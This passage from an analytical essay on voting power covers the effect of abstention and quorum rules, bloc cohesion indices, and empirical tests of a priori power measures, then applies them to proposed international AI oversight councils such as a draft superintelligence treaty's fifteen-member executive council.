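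The Shapley-Shubik index needs a different model here, because members in its queue joined only the yes side. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2020), in *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels of approval*, use a roll call. Members vote in a random order, each choosing any option with equal probability, and the pivot is the member whose vote settles the result, whatever the remaining members do. When the only options are yes and no, this gives the ordinary index. In the example with A, B and C, C settles the result with probability 1/3 when voting first, by voting no, and with probability 5/9 when voting second or third. C's index is the average, 13/27 or 0.481, and A and B have 0.259 each. The normalised Banzhaf figures are closer together, at 0.385 for C and 0.308 each for A and B. On the three-member board, each member's index is 1/3 under both rules,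 despite the difference between 5/9 and 4/9.

In 2003, Josep Freixas and William Zwicker extended ternary games to allow any number of ordered *levels of approval* and ordered outcomes. For example, an oversight board might let its members vote for refusal, approval with conditions or full approval, and have the same three options for its decision. One member's vote may then rule out refusal, and a later member's vote may settle whether the board attaches conditions. Kurz and colleagues find a pivot for each of the two boundaries between outcomes and average the results, but note that other researchers have defined the index differently.

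Decisiveness becomes harder to define as the number of voting options grows. Freixas and Pons (2021), in *An Appropriate Way to Extend the Banzhaf Index for Multiple Levels of Approval*, prove that with more than three ordered options, the most widely used extension of the Banzhaf index can conflict with the desirability relation. That relation compares members by what their votes can do under the rule. *Criticality in Games with Multiple Levels of Approval* treats the definition of a critical vote as more important than the choice of probabilities.

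### The Security Council

The UN Charter requires nine yes votes for Security Council decisions on non-procedural matters, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this makes a permanent member's abstention a veto. Felsenthal and Machover (2014) recount in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* that, in practice, the Council has not treated abstention as a veto since 1946, refusal to take part in the vote since 1947, or absence since 1950. No legally binding authority made this interpretation, and the Charter's text still does not reflect it.

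A permanent member's abstention can therefore have the same effect as a yes or a no. If all five permanent members abstain and nine of the ten rotating members vote yes, the resolution passes, as it would if the five had voted yes. If only eight rotating members vote yes, it fails, as it would if the five had voted no. A rotating member's abstention always has the same effect as a no, because it doesn't count toward the nine yes votes required.

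The yes-or-no model, with its quota of 39 and weight of 7 for each permanent member, cannot represent this practice. Freixas and Zwicker's weighted form can, because it gives each member one weight for a yes and another for a no, and counts an abstention as zero. The quota is 9. A permanent member's yes counts as 1 and its no as −6, while a rotating member's yes counts as 1 and its no as 0. If one permanent member votes no, the total is at most 14 − 6 = 8, so the resolution fails.

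Felsenthal and Machover compare the literal rule with a mixed model, in which permanent members have three options and rotating members have two. Freixas and Palacios give all 15 members three options. In each model, a member's options are equally likely. The ratios and the last probability of passing are calculated from their figures and the voting rule.

| Model | Permanent member's measure | Rotating member's measure | Ratio | Chance that a resolution passes |
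|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 0.0518 | 0.0051 | 10.1 | 2.6% |
| Only permanent members can abstain | 0.078 | 0.024 | 3.2 | 4.0% |
| All members can abstain | 0.0227 | 0.0111 | 2.0 | 1.0% |

The gap shrinks mainly because resolutions no longer need all five permanent members to vote yes. When some of them abstain, a resolution needs yes votes from more of the rotating members, so their votes are decisive more often.

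In the mixed model, abstention reduces the ratio of a permanent member's voting power to a rotating member's from ten to one to 3.2 to one, although this research is often summarised as showing a fall to about two to one. Felsenthal and Machover's normalised figures appear to support the lower ratio, at 0.1038 for a permanent member and 0.0481 for a rotating one, compared with 0.1669 and 0.0165 in the yes-or-no model. But they normalise raw counts of decisive cases, and the two kinds of member face different numbers of possible cases. The other members can vote in 82,944 ways from a permanent member's point of view and in 124,416 ways from a rotating member's. Normalising the measures themselves, rather than the counts, gives 0.124 and 0.038. The ratio is about two to one only if rotating members also abstain a third of the time.

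Freixas and Lucchetti find that permanent members have an advantage in passing resolutions, even though each member's yes counts once. The step from yes to abstention has a measure of 0.0146 for a permanent member and 0.0111 for a rotating member. This is because any of five permanent members can veto a resolution that a rotating member supports, while only four can veto one that a permanent member supports. The step from abstention to no adds 0.0080 for a permanent member and nothing for a rotating one.

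Abstention also makes measures of voting power diverge. In any yes-or-no game, the Banzhaf measure and Coleman's powers to prevent and to initiate action all give the same ratio between two members, which is ten to one between permanent and rotating members of the Council. When every member can also abstain, Freixas and Palacios's figures give a ratio of 2.8 to one for preventing action and 1.7 to one for initiating it. By lowering its support, a rotating member could have stopped 36% of the resolutions that pass, compared with 10% in the yes-or-no model.

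The Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on that dispute. An oversight board could reasonably adopt a similar rule for a developer when the board votes on that developer's application. But if approval still required five yes votes out of nine seats, the developer's abstention would have the same effect as a vote against its own application. Counting only the votes cast would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a majority of eight is also five.

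### When staying away works better than voting no

Absence differs from abstention when the voting rule depends on who attends. In *Majorities with a quorum*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2010) therefore let members vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay at home. They also distinguish four kinds of majority.

| Majority | Yes votes must exceed half of | Abstaining | Staying away | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
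| Simple | Yes and no votes | Neutral | Neutral | Swedish parliament |
| Of those present | All members present | Same as no | Neutral | Finnish parliament |
| Of those not abstaining | All members except abstainers | Neutral | Same as no | None known |
| Absolute | All members | Same as no | Same as no | Spain's Congress of Deputies, for organic laws |

Under all four, an opponent can never do better than vote no. With a *participation quorum*, which makes a vote valid only if enough members attend, an opponent can sometimes do better by staying away. Suppose the nine-seat board has a quorum of five and a simple majority rule. Four members support an application, four are absent, and the last opposes it. If the opponent attends and votes no, the application passes by four to one. If the opponent stays away, only four members are present and the board cannot approve anything.

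Staying away is a risky tactic for an opponent of a proposal who does not know how many others will attend. If each of the other eight members is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or stay away, then in 5% of cases staying away blocks a proposal that would have passed despite a no vote. In 13% of cases, it lets through a proposal that a no vote would have stopped, because the others form a quorum and the yes side leads by exactly one vote. With a quorum of seven, staying away is the better choice in 9% of cases and voting no in 4%.

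A quorum of seven also gives any three members a veto that majority rule does not. If the three developers vote no, the other six can outvote them, but if all three stay away, the other six cannot hold a valid vote. The veto fails if even one developer attends, because that brings the number present to seven. With a loyalty of 0.9, all three would follow a bloc decision to stay away only 73% of the time.

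Opponents can block a proposal by staying away only if supporters and neutral members together fall short of the quorum. A neutral member who attends but abstains may therefore help a proposal pass by counting toward the quorum. Under simple majority without a quorum, abstaining and staying away have the same effect.

Other kinds of quorum create different incentives. An *approval quorum*, used in German referendums, requires a minimum number of yes votes. It gives opponents no reason to stay away, because neither a no vote nor an absence counts towards it. Until 1890, the US Congress counted only yes and no votes towards its quorum, so members could avoid counting towards it by not voting, without leaving the chamber. Laruelle and Valenciano favour requiring a majority of those not abstaining. This rule has a built-in participation quorum, since each absence counts against the proposal,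 but opponents gain nothing by staying away.

A supporter never regrets voting yes under any of these rules, but an opponent may regret voting no. *Preferences, actions and voting rules* (2012) concludes more generally that, with four options, members' preferences no longer determine how they act. This is also a problem for the indices, because the definition of decisiveness by steps relies on a single order from no up to yes. Under a participation quorum there is no such order, since either staying away or voting no can be the stronger form of opposition. Laruelle and Valenciano point out that Freixas and Zwicker's levels of approval exclude rules with such a quorum for this reason.

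### Abstaining from the bloc line

A reluctant bloc member can also break with the bloc's line by abstaining instead of voting against it. Suppose yes votes must outnumber no votes and the developers' line is yes. A developer who votes yes adds one vote to the yes side's lead, one who abstains leaves the lead unchanged, and one who votes no reduces it by one. Compared with a yes vote, abstaining therefore lowers the lead by one vote and voting no lowers it by two.

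The table gives the chance that the nine-seat board approves an application if each of the six outsiders is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain.

| Rule and bloc line | All three developers follow the line | One abstains | One votes against the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes must outnumber no, line is yes | 89% | 77% | 60% |
| Yes must outnumber no, line is no | 4% | 11% | 23% |
| Five yes votes needed, line is yes | 65% | 32% | 32% |
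| Five yes votes needed, line is no | 2% | 2% | 10% |

When only votes cast count and the bloc wants approval, an abstention lowers its chance of success by 12 percentage points and a defection lowers it by 30. When approval takes five yes votes, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. A developer's abstention therefore hurts a bloc that wants to approve a training run as much as a defection would, but it doesn't hurt a bloc that wants to stop one.

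Under the first rule, the advantage of abstention over defection depends partly on whether other members also abstain. If all six outsiders vote and one developer abstains, eight votes are cast, a majority is five, and the two rules give the same result.

The loyalty model assumes that whenever a developer doesn't vote with their bloc, they vote for the other side. Under a rule that counts only votes cast, a developer who votes with the bloc 90% of the time and against it the rest adds 0.8 votes to its lead on average, while one who abstains the rest of the time adds 0.9. Combining abstentions and defections into one disloyalty figure therefore makes a bloc look weaker than it is.

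### How often do members abstain?

A voting rule may allow abstention, but it does not determine how often members will abstain. Giving yes, no and abstention equal probability is the obvious extension of the coin toss, and it has the same weakness, because the result depends on which options one lists. Felsenthal and Machover themselves call equal thirds "more debatable" than even odds of yes and no.

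Braham and Steffen object to treating abstention as simply a third way to vote. Lindner (2005) takes up their argument in *Voting Games with Abstention*, and Freixas and Palacios summarise it. The argument is that members first decide whether to form an opinion on a proposal at all, and only those who do then choose between yes and no. If each decision were a fair coin toss, members would abstain half the time, vote yes a quarter of the time and vote no a quarter of the time, which is no less neutral than giving all three options equal probability.

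On the three-member board, the effect of this choice has a simple form. If each member abstains with probability t and is otherwise equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of deciding the result is

- (1 + t²)/2 if yes votes must outnumber no votes
- (1 − t²)/2 if the proposal needs two yes votes.

Equal thirds give members a power of 5/9 under the first rule and 4/9 under the second, and the two coin tosses give 5/8 and 3/8. The first rule gives members more power whenever t is above zero, so the disputed assumption affects the size of the difference but not which rule gives more power.

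Freixas and Palacios discuss a more cautious approach, suggested by Felsenthal and Machover, which leaves the probability of abstention open until there is evidence or an argument for a particular value. These are the results for the nine-seat board without blocs, over a range of abstention probabilities.

| Chance that a member abstains | Measure if yes must outnumber no | Measure if approval takes five yes votes |
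|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 10% | 0.281 | 0.263 |
| 20% | 0.297 | 0.232 |
| One third | 0.324 | 0.171 |

If members abstain on one proposal in ten, the yes-or-no measure is off by less than 4% under either rule, which is probably accurate enough for most purposes. If they abstain on one in three, it overstates a member's power by 60% when approval takes five yes votes.

The Security Council is much more sensitive to low rates of abstention, because one abstention by a permanent member removes what the yes-or-no model treats as a veto. If all 15 members abstain 10% of the time, the ratio of a permanent member's power to a rotating member's falls from 10.1 to 4.5. Allowing abstention raises a permanent member's measured power from 0.0518 to 0.078 if rotating members still vote yes half the time, but lowers it to 0.0227 if they vote yes only a third of the time. Permanent members have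 more power than rotating members in all these versions, but a claim about how many times as much is incomplete without the assumed rate of abstention.

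## How is cohesion measured, and do the indices fit real votes?

The earlier calculations assumed that each developer follows the bloc's line 90% of the time. Once the nine-seat board has held some votes, anyone with access to its records can estimate the actual rate. Political scientists have measured party unity from voting records for a century, and their oldest measure is still the most common.

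### The Rice index and the agreement index

Stuart Rice introduced his index of cohesion in a 1924 doctoral thesis. For one group on one vote,

Rice index = |yes − no| / (yes + no),

where yes and no are the numbers of votes cast by the group's own members. The index is 1 if the group is unanimous and 0 if it divides evenly. A group's overall score is usually its average over all the votes in a year or a term. On any single vote, the three developers can score only 1 or 1/3.

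The Rice index ignores abstentions, which are a third option in the European Parliament. Hix, Noury and Roland (2005), in *Power to the Parties*, studied that parliament from 1979 to 2001 with an *agreement index* that includes them. If M is the largest of the group's yes, no and abstention counts, and T is their total, then

agreement index = (M − (T − M)/2) / T.

This index is 1 when everyone chooses the same option and 0 when the group divides equally among the three.

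| Votes of three developers | Rice index | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 1 | 1 |
| Two yes, one no | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two yes, one abstention | 1 | 0.50 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 |
| Three abstentions | Undefined | 1 |

Hix and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the Rice index and the agreement index on European Parliament votes. The indices differed most for parties that abstained as a bloc. If 30 members of a party of 40 abstain, six vote yes and four vote no, the Rice index is 0.2 and the agreement index is 0.625.

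When nobody abstains, the agreement index equals 0.25 plus 0.75 times the Rice index, so an evenly divided bloc with a Rice index of 0 has an agreement index of 0.25. The agreement index also treats a developer who abstains the same as one who votes against the bloc's line, so a board that wants to know how its blocs behave should count abstentions and defections separately.

### Small groups look more united than they are

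Suppose the three developers do not form a bloc and each votes by tossing a coin. They are unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so their average Rice score is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.5. A large party whose members tossed coins would score almost zero.

*Correcting for Small Group Inflation of Roll-Call Cohesion Scores* (Desposato 2005) shows that the same bias affects every standard measure of cohesion, including agreement indices. In his simplest model, all members vote yes independently with the same probability, so a fair measure should give groups of every size the same score. The table shows the average Rice score in that model.

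| Group size | Chance of yes 50% | Chance of yes 60% | Chance of yes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

(For the 60% column, Desposato prints 0.456 for a group of three, which leaves out the case where all three vote no, and 0.3 for a very large group, although his formula gives 0.2.)

The bias arises because a lopsided vote in either direction raises the index. If each member has a 60% chance of voting yes, most members of a group of three will still vote no 35% of the time, compared with 17% for a group of ten. These votes raise the index when they should lower it. They become rare, and the bias disappears, when a group is large or its members are nearly certain to vote the same way.

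Desposato suspects that this explains the common finding that small parties are more united than large ones. He cites studies of the Swiss and European parliaments, Brazil's constituent assembly and the US Congress. In each, the groups that scored highest were small.

The bias also makes it easy to find blocs where none exist. On a nine-seat board without blocs, the whole board has an average Rice score of 0.273 and the developers have one of 0.5, so the developers appear to be a distinct group. Desposato (2003), in *Comparing Group and Subgroup Cohesion Scores*, warns that using the scores to test for distinct blocs practically guarantees a significant result. (The figure of 0.273 is also each member's Banzhaf measure. Under simple majority with independent voting, the average margin equals the sum of the members' measures, which is 2.46 votes here, and dividing either by nine gives 0.273.)

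Desposato's remedy is to shrink the larger group. For each vote, one calculates the average score of all possible samples of r members, with the same r for every group. If a group of R members casts Y yes votes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b members from a, the adjusted score is

the sum over k from 0 to r of [C(Y, k) × C(R − Y, r − k) / C(R, r)] × |2k − r| / r.

If the whole board votes six to three, for example, its raw score is 0.33. Of the 84 possible samples of three members, 21 are unanimous and score 1, and the rest score 1/3, so the adjusted score is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.5. Three independent voters also score 0.5 on average. The developers' score should be compared with this adjusted score. The developers, governments and public-interest organisations have three seats each, so their scores can be compared with each other without adjustment.

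### From a Rice score to a correlation

The models of partly cohesive blocs need a correlation or a loyalty, and for a group of three the Rice index leads directly to both. When three members are unanimous, all three pairs of them agree. When they split, one pair in three agrees. The Rice score is therefore the share of pairs that agree, and if members vote yes half the time,

correlation = 2 × average Rice score − 1.

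At a loyalty of c = 0.9, the developers are unanimous on 73% of proposals and split on 27%, so their average score is 0.73 + 0.27/3 = 0.82 and the correlation is 0.64. This matches the loyalty model's formula for the correlation, (2c − 1)², so an analyst can work back from the score to c. For larger groups, an analyst can count agreeing pairs directly. The same count works for pairs from different groups.

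The conversion fails if the developers usually vote yes. Three developers who each favour 90% of applications, independently of one another, also have an average Rice score of 0.82, although the correlation between their votes is zero. If a is the share of pairs that agree and every member votes yes with the same frequency m, the general formula is

correlation = (a − m² − (1 − m)²) / (2m(1 − m)).

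If any two developers agree on 82% of votes (a = 0.82), this index is 0.64 when each votes yes half the time (m = 0.5) and 0 when each votes yes 90% of the time (m = 0.9). An outsider's power can still be the same in both cases. If the six outsiders vote independently, each is equally likely to vote yes or no, and the quota is 5, an outsider's power depends only on how often the developers split, and it is 0.198 in both cases. But in the second case the developers agree only as often as they would by chance, so they have no shared position for anyone to control.

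A short voting record leaves a large margin of error. If the developers' true loyalty is 0.9, they should split on five or six of the board's first 20 proposals on average, but the count will fall between two and nine in about 96% of such records. The table shows what an analyst would conclude from each count.

| Splits in 20 votes | Estimated correlation | Estimated loyalty | Outsider's power | Effect of the line |
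|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.172 | 0.732 |
| 5.4 (the average) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.198 | 0.636 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.227 | 0.509 |

With twenty votes, the standard error is 0.07 for the average Rice score and 0.13 for the correlation. Halving either takes four times as many votes, so a board that decided ten applications a year would need eight years of records. Twenty votes are too few to show how strong the bloc is, but they are usually enough to show that the developers vote together. If the developers voted independently, they would split nine times or fewer in less than 1% of twenty-vote records.

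### Proposals that never reach a vote

Recording more votes reduces the random error in the estimated loyalty, but not the bias from votes missing from the record. Suppose a straw poll precedes each meeting, and applicants withdraw half of the applications that divide the developers in the poll. If the developers' true loyalty is 0.9, they will split on 16% of the recorded votes instead of 27%, and their estimated loyalty will be about 0.945. If the board instead approved uncontroversial applications without a recorded vote, most recorded votes would be on disputed applications, and the developers would look less united than they are.

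Bressanelli and colleagues compared votes in the European Parliament between 1999 and 2011 and found that centrist political groups, but not others, were more united on laws that negotiators had settled in an "early agreement" before the plenary vote. They had expected groups to work harder to enforce discipline on these votes because a deal's failure in plenary is damaging. A centrist group's cohesion score therefore depends partly on how many such deals it has to defend.

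The problem is greater in the EU Council, where the final vote is often almost a formality. Petróczy and Csató calculate that only 13.2% of the ways in which the 27 governments can divide would pass a proposal under the current rule, so if governments voted by tossing coins, the Council would reject about seven proposals in eight. In practice, the EU's institutions keep amending a proposal until it has a qualified majority or a consensus. Felsenthal and Machover describe this process as a series of informal straw polls held with the formal rule in mind. On their account, the rule still influences the text when the final vote is unanimous, but the record of final votes does not show who had to compromise.

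Even a complete voting record would not explain why members agree. Hix, Noury and Roland (2008), in *Voting patterns and alliance formation in the European Parliament*, find it puzzling that members follow their political groups' voting instructions, because the electorate does not punish a group for being divided. A bloc on an oversight board could also vote together without any formal sanction, and its Rice score would be the same if its members simply shared an opinion.

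### Did French deputies move towards power?

Better estimates of cohesion improve the inputs to an index, but they do not show whether politicians care about the power it measures. In *A test of the adequacy of the power index*, Riker (1959) asked whether politicians maximise power, as economists had long assumed people maximise profit. He examined the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954, when its roughly 626 deputies often changed parties.

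Riker treated each party as a solid bloc and each deputy without a party as a bloc of one. The membership of these blocs changed 42 times in the two years, sometimes because of a death or a by-election but mostly because deputies switched blocs. He computed every bloc's Shapley-Shubik index before and after each change, divided it equally among the bloc's members, and checked whether the deputies who switched had gained. The result was negative or at best inconclusive.

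Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Voting Power and Parliamentary Defections*, repeated the test with the Banzhaf measure. They thought that a deputy who wants power would want influence over bills, not a share of a prize. They used the composite calculation, assuming that each party decided its position by internal majority. These are four of the moves they analysed:

| Move | Power before | Power after | Change |
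|---|---|---|---|
| From a party of 56 to a party of 46 | 0.0207 | 0.0197 | −5% |
| From a party of 88 to sitting alone | 0.0279 | 0.0033 | −88% |
| From a party of 26 to a party of 75 | 0.0133 | 0.0255 | +91% |
| From sitting alone to a party of 71 | 0.0036 | 0.0251 | +593% |

The full table lists 39 moves, some by several deputies together. The deputies lost power in 29 of them and gained it in 10. Counted individually, 47 deputies lost power and 15 gained it.

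Every move to a larger bloc increased the deputy's power, and every move to a smaller one reduced it. In an assembly with many parties, a party's power is roughly proportional to its size, while a member's influence inside the party falls only with the square root of its size, so belonging to a larger party is better on balance. The test therefore amounts to asking whether deputies moved to larger parties, and mostly they did not. (With few parties the reverse can happen. If one member of a 50-member party in the game [51; 50, 49, 1] joins the lone member, the game becomes [51; 49, 49, 2] and the deputy's power rises from 0.084 to 0.25.)

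Sixteen of the 29 losses came from deputies who left a party to sit alone. Some of them may have been on their way to another party, since seven of the ten gains went to lone deputies who joined one. Counting the two steps separately would record a loss and a gain when the deputy only changed parties. Still, the number of separate blocs in the Assembly rose from 13 to more than 20, whereas Felsenthal and Machover would have expected power-seeking to lead a few large parties to absorb the rest.

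The assumption that each party votes as a bloc is also doubtful for some of these deputies. The Communists voted as one, and the Socialists nearly so, but many deputies in the centre and on the right voted much more freely. If a party lets its members vote as they like, joining or leaving it changes a deputy's power much less than the calculation implies.

Neither result refutes the indices, which can measure power accurately even if deputies do not act on them. Felsenthal and Machover had not expected the hypothesis to succeed, because nobody can estimate these figures by intuition and because a deputy who wanted power would care about actual power rather than a priori power. Riker had argued that the two would hardly differ in this Assembly, but Felsenthal and Machover found his argument unconvincing. The test does weaken any prediction that members will form or leave blocs to increase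 their power as measured by an index, including the predictions about the best size for a bloc.

### How close are real elections?

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption of independent voting directly in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. They considered two-level systems such as the US Electoral College, where citizens decide how their state votes and the states' votes decide the presidency. A citizen's power in such a system is the chance of deciding the state's result multiplied by the chance that the state then decides the national one.

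If n citizens vote by tossing coins, the standard deviation of the share voting for one party is 0.5/√n, so larger electorates produce closer results in percentage terms. The probability that one vote is decisive is about 0.8/√n, which is the basis of Penrose's *square-root rule* for an assembly of nations. In Penrose's example, a citizen of a nation of 400 million has a tenth as much influence over the nation's position as a citizen of a nation of 4 million, so the larger nation needs ten times as many votes in the assembly to make all citizens equally powerful.

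If citizens share a probability of voting yes that varies from one election to the next, large electorates do not produce closer results, so the chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/n instead and the larger country needs 100 times as many votes. The two figures for the nine-seat board follow the same pattern, since 0.273 is close to 0.8/√9 and the Shapley-Shubik index is exactly 1/9.

The two assumptions imply different margins of victory, which Gelman and colleagues checked against each state's result in every presidential election from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to n, the number of voters, raised to some power. Independent voting implies an exponent of −0.5, and an exponent of 0 means size has no effect. The best fit was −0.16. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. Its typical margin would be 6.2 times smaller than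 Vermont's under independent voting, but is only 1.8 times smaller with the fitted exponent.

They repeated the analysis for both houses of US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections, leaving out contests in which the losing party received less than 10% of the vote. Every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Together, the results suggest that margins shrink roughly as n^−0.1, which makes the chance of a decisive vote proportional to n^−0.9.

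A simulation supports their explanation. They shifted the presidential results in all congressional districts so that each election was tied nationally, then assigned the districts to states at random. This removed national, regional and state-wide swings but kept the differences between districts. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what independent voting predicts, so real margins depart from the square-root rule because voters in the same place respond to the same events.

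Even a slight correlation between voters can cause large swings in a big electorate. If the correlation between any two votes is 0.01, the standard deviation of the result in an electorate of a million is 5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points if votes are independent. The coin-toss model, which assumes independence, then overstates one voter's chance of being decisive by a factor of 100. On a board of nine, the same correlation increases the standard deviation by only 4%. The evidence against the Banzhaf measure is therefore much stronger for large electorates than for small boards, where only substantial correlation matters.

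The study also leaves the upper level largely untested. Gelman and colleagues take a state's chance of deciding the presidency to be roughly proportional to its electoral votes, and they check this by assuming that the states vote at random. That check does not show how representatives vote among themselves, which is what matters for a board whose members each have one vote.

### Square-root or proportional weights

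Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes proportional to population are basically fair and that square-root weights are unfair to people in large countries. Raising population to the power 0.9 would give Penrose's larger nation 63 times as many votes as the smaller one, but Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend this rule because the proportional rule is close to it and easier to explain.

Their data also undermine another argument for making voting power proportional to the square root of the electorate. A representative elected by 51% to 49% has the net support of only 2% of the voters, and one could make the representative's voting power proportional to the expected net support, measured in votes. If people vote independently, this expected net support grows with the square root of the electorate. But if percentage margins hardly depend on the electorate's size, it grows almost in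 proportion to the electorate.

The median-voter model of Kurz, Maaser and Napel leads to proportionality in a different way. It assumes that opinions are correlated only within constituencies, so a delegate's chance of being decisive approaches the delegate's Shapley-Shubik index. Petróczy and Csató explain that one citizen's influence on the delegate's position is inversely proportional to the constituency's population, so fairness requires the delegates' Shapley-Shubik indices to be proportional to population. They judge the EU Council's rule by this standard.

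This result strengthens the case for the Shapley-Shubik index in large assemblies that choose a point on a scale, but not on a small board that votes yes or no on a finished application. Agreement among citizens within each country also does not make the countries' delegates agree with each other.

### Do a priori indices have to fit?

Felsenthal and Machover answer criticism of this kind by saying that a priori measures are mainly meant to assess rules, not to describe how people vote. In 1995, the EU gave its four largest members ten votes each. This equalised the part of their power that comes from the rule, but it could not equalise their diplomatic skill or political weight and was not intended to. To measure the part that comes from the rule, an analyst has to ignore everything known about the members. Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, makes the related argument that an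 analyst should count every possible combination of choices equally because every voter has the right to choose either way.

Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns; nobody suggests, for example, giving Utah extra electoral votes because its elections are rarely close. But they point out that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. It can, for instance, allow neighbours to vote alike. Depending on how strong that tendency is, the chance of being decisive can be proportional to 1/√n, 1/n or anything between. They argue that an a priori rule should at least be right on average for the kind of body people apply it to.

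The defence succeeds for conclusions that do not depend on probabilities. Luxembourg's vote in 1958 could not change any outcome, no matter how the other governments voted. A veto and the equality of two interchangeable seats also follow from the voting rule alone, so no voting record can refute them.

Square-root weighting aims to give citizens equal influence, but it works only if large electorates produce much closer results than small ones, and the data contradict this assumption. Felsenthal and Machover's claim that a priori power is the best long-run estimate of actual power is a forecast, so voting records can also provide evidence against it.

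Other evidence is more favourable to the indices. Felsenthal and Machover cite Leech's study of large companies with a few big shareholders and many small ones, in which the Banzhaf index matched experts' judgements of the big shareholders' power much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did. Petróczy and Csató cite a 2004 study by Kauppi and Widgrén in which power politics could explain up to 90% of the member states' shares of the EU budget, although they add that its role may be smaller. The budget result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country's size affects both its votes and its claims on the budget.

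Felsenthal and Machover (2001) called for a unified approach to a priori and actual power in *Myths and meanings of voting power*. They later added that any theory of actual power should reduce to a valid a priori measure when there is no information about the members. The loyalty model meets this requirement, since it gives the Banzhaf measure at c = 1/2.

Recent work on the EU Council also modifies the a priori model. Petróczy and Csató report that Kleinowski's 2024 model drops the assumption that all coalitions are equally likely and excludes some of them to reflect the European Commission's control of the agenda. In a 2025 paper, Kleinowski uses the same approach to show that Brexit substantially increased the ability of the seven most populous members to block proposals. Petróczy and Csató's January 2026 study keeps the standard Shapley-Shubik index and varies the voting thresholds.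 They find that the share of divisions that pass a proposal could rise from 13.2% to 20.8% without changing any country's index by more than 3.5%. These percentages describe the voting rule, where an a priori index is most useful, and do not predict how many proposals the Council would adopt.

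## Who would hold power on proposed AI oversight councils?

Several published proposals for international AI councils describe their voting rules in enough detail for the same kind of calculation. Two are draft treaties meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. Another is a plan for a group of countries to build advanced AI together. All are sketches that no government has adopted. Their wording is sometimes unclear, so many figures below depend on how one reads a clause. Unless stated otherwise, the figures are based on members voting independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no.

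### A council of fifteen governments

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. The draft is intended as an illustration, written by people who say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

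Under *Article III*, an International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the ban. It has a Conference in which every member state has one vote, a Technical Secretariat headed by a Director-General, and an Executive Council of 15 governments. Five Council seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, five each year.

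Each Council member has one vote, and nobody has a veto. Most decisions need a majority, including approval of a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site). Appointing or recalling the Director-General needs two-thirds. Under *Article IV*, the Council can grant exceptions to the training ban by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The calculations here assume that both thresholds are counted out of all 15 seats, so a majority is eight yes votes and two-thirds is ten.

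In a majority decision, a member's vote is decisive when exactly seven of the other 14 members vote yes. This happens in 3,432 of the 16,384 ways the others can vote, which gives a Banzhaf measure of 0.209. For an exception, exactly nine of the others must vote yes, which happens in 2,002 of those ways and gives a measure of 0.122. Permanent and elected members have equal power by this measure, whereas in the yes-or-no model of the Security Council a permanent member has ten times the power of a rotating one.

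The permanent members' remaining advantage is that they never leave. If 150 other countries took equal turns in the ten elected seats, each would sit on the Council one year in fifteen. Its measure on exceptions would average 0.008 over the long run, compared with 0.122 for a permanent member.

The next table shows what happens if the permanent members form blocs.

| | Eight votes needed | Ten votes needed |
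|---|---|---|
| Any member, with no blocs | 0.209 | 0.122 |
| The five permanent members as one solid bloc | 0.891 | 0.622 |
| One permanent member, if the five decide their line by majority | 0.334 | 0.233 |
| An elected member facing that bloc | 0.070 | 0.124 |
| An elected member facing two separate blocs, of three and two permanent members | 0.158 | 0.121 |

When eight votes are enough, a solid bloc of five reduces an elected member's power by two-thirds. When ten are needed, the member's measured power hardly changes, but the bloc raises the share of exceptions that pass from 15% to 31%. The share of those approvals that an elected member could have stopped by changing its vote falls from 40% to 20%. The bloc could have stopped almost all of them, since an exception can pass without its support only if all ten elected members vote in favor.

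The five are unlikely to act as one bloc. The United States and China lead the world in AI and compete with each other, and the treaty would not bind the five to a common line. The figures for a solid bloc are therefore best read as a limiting case. The last row could represent France, the United Kingdom and the United States in one bloc and China and Russia in another, which is probably closer to present alliances. Even if the five agreed on a line, defections would reduce its effect on an exception, from 0.622 to 0.495 at a loyalty of 0.9.

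### Ten elected members against five permanent ones

The two-thirds rule matters most when the groups oppose each other. Suppose the ten elected members favour an exception, perhaps for medical AI, and the five permanent members all vote against it. The exception then needs all ten elected votes to reach two-thirds. If each elected member stays loyal with probability c, independently of the others, it passes with probability c¹⁰.

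| Elected members' loyalty | Ten votes needed | Ten votes needed, and permanent members equally likely to defect | Eight votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

A group whose members each defect on one proposal in ten would fail to pass its exception about two times in three. With a quota of eight, it could lose two members' votes and still pass the exception, so it would nearly always succeed. The third column applies the same loyalty rate to both sides, because a permanent member who defects can replace an elected member who does.

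The permanent members can easily block an exception, but they can hardly ever pass one that the elected bloc opposes. Their five votes are enough only if at least five of the ten elected members defect, which happens less than once in 600 votes at a loyalty of 0.9.

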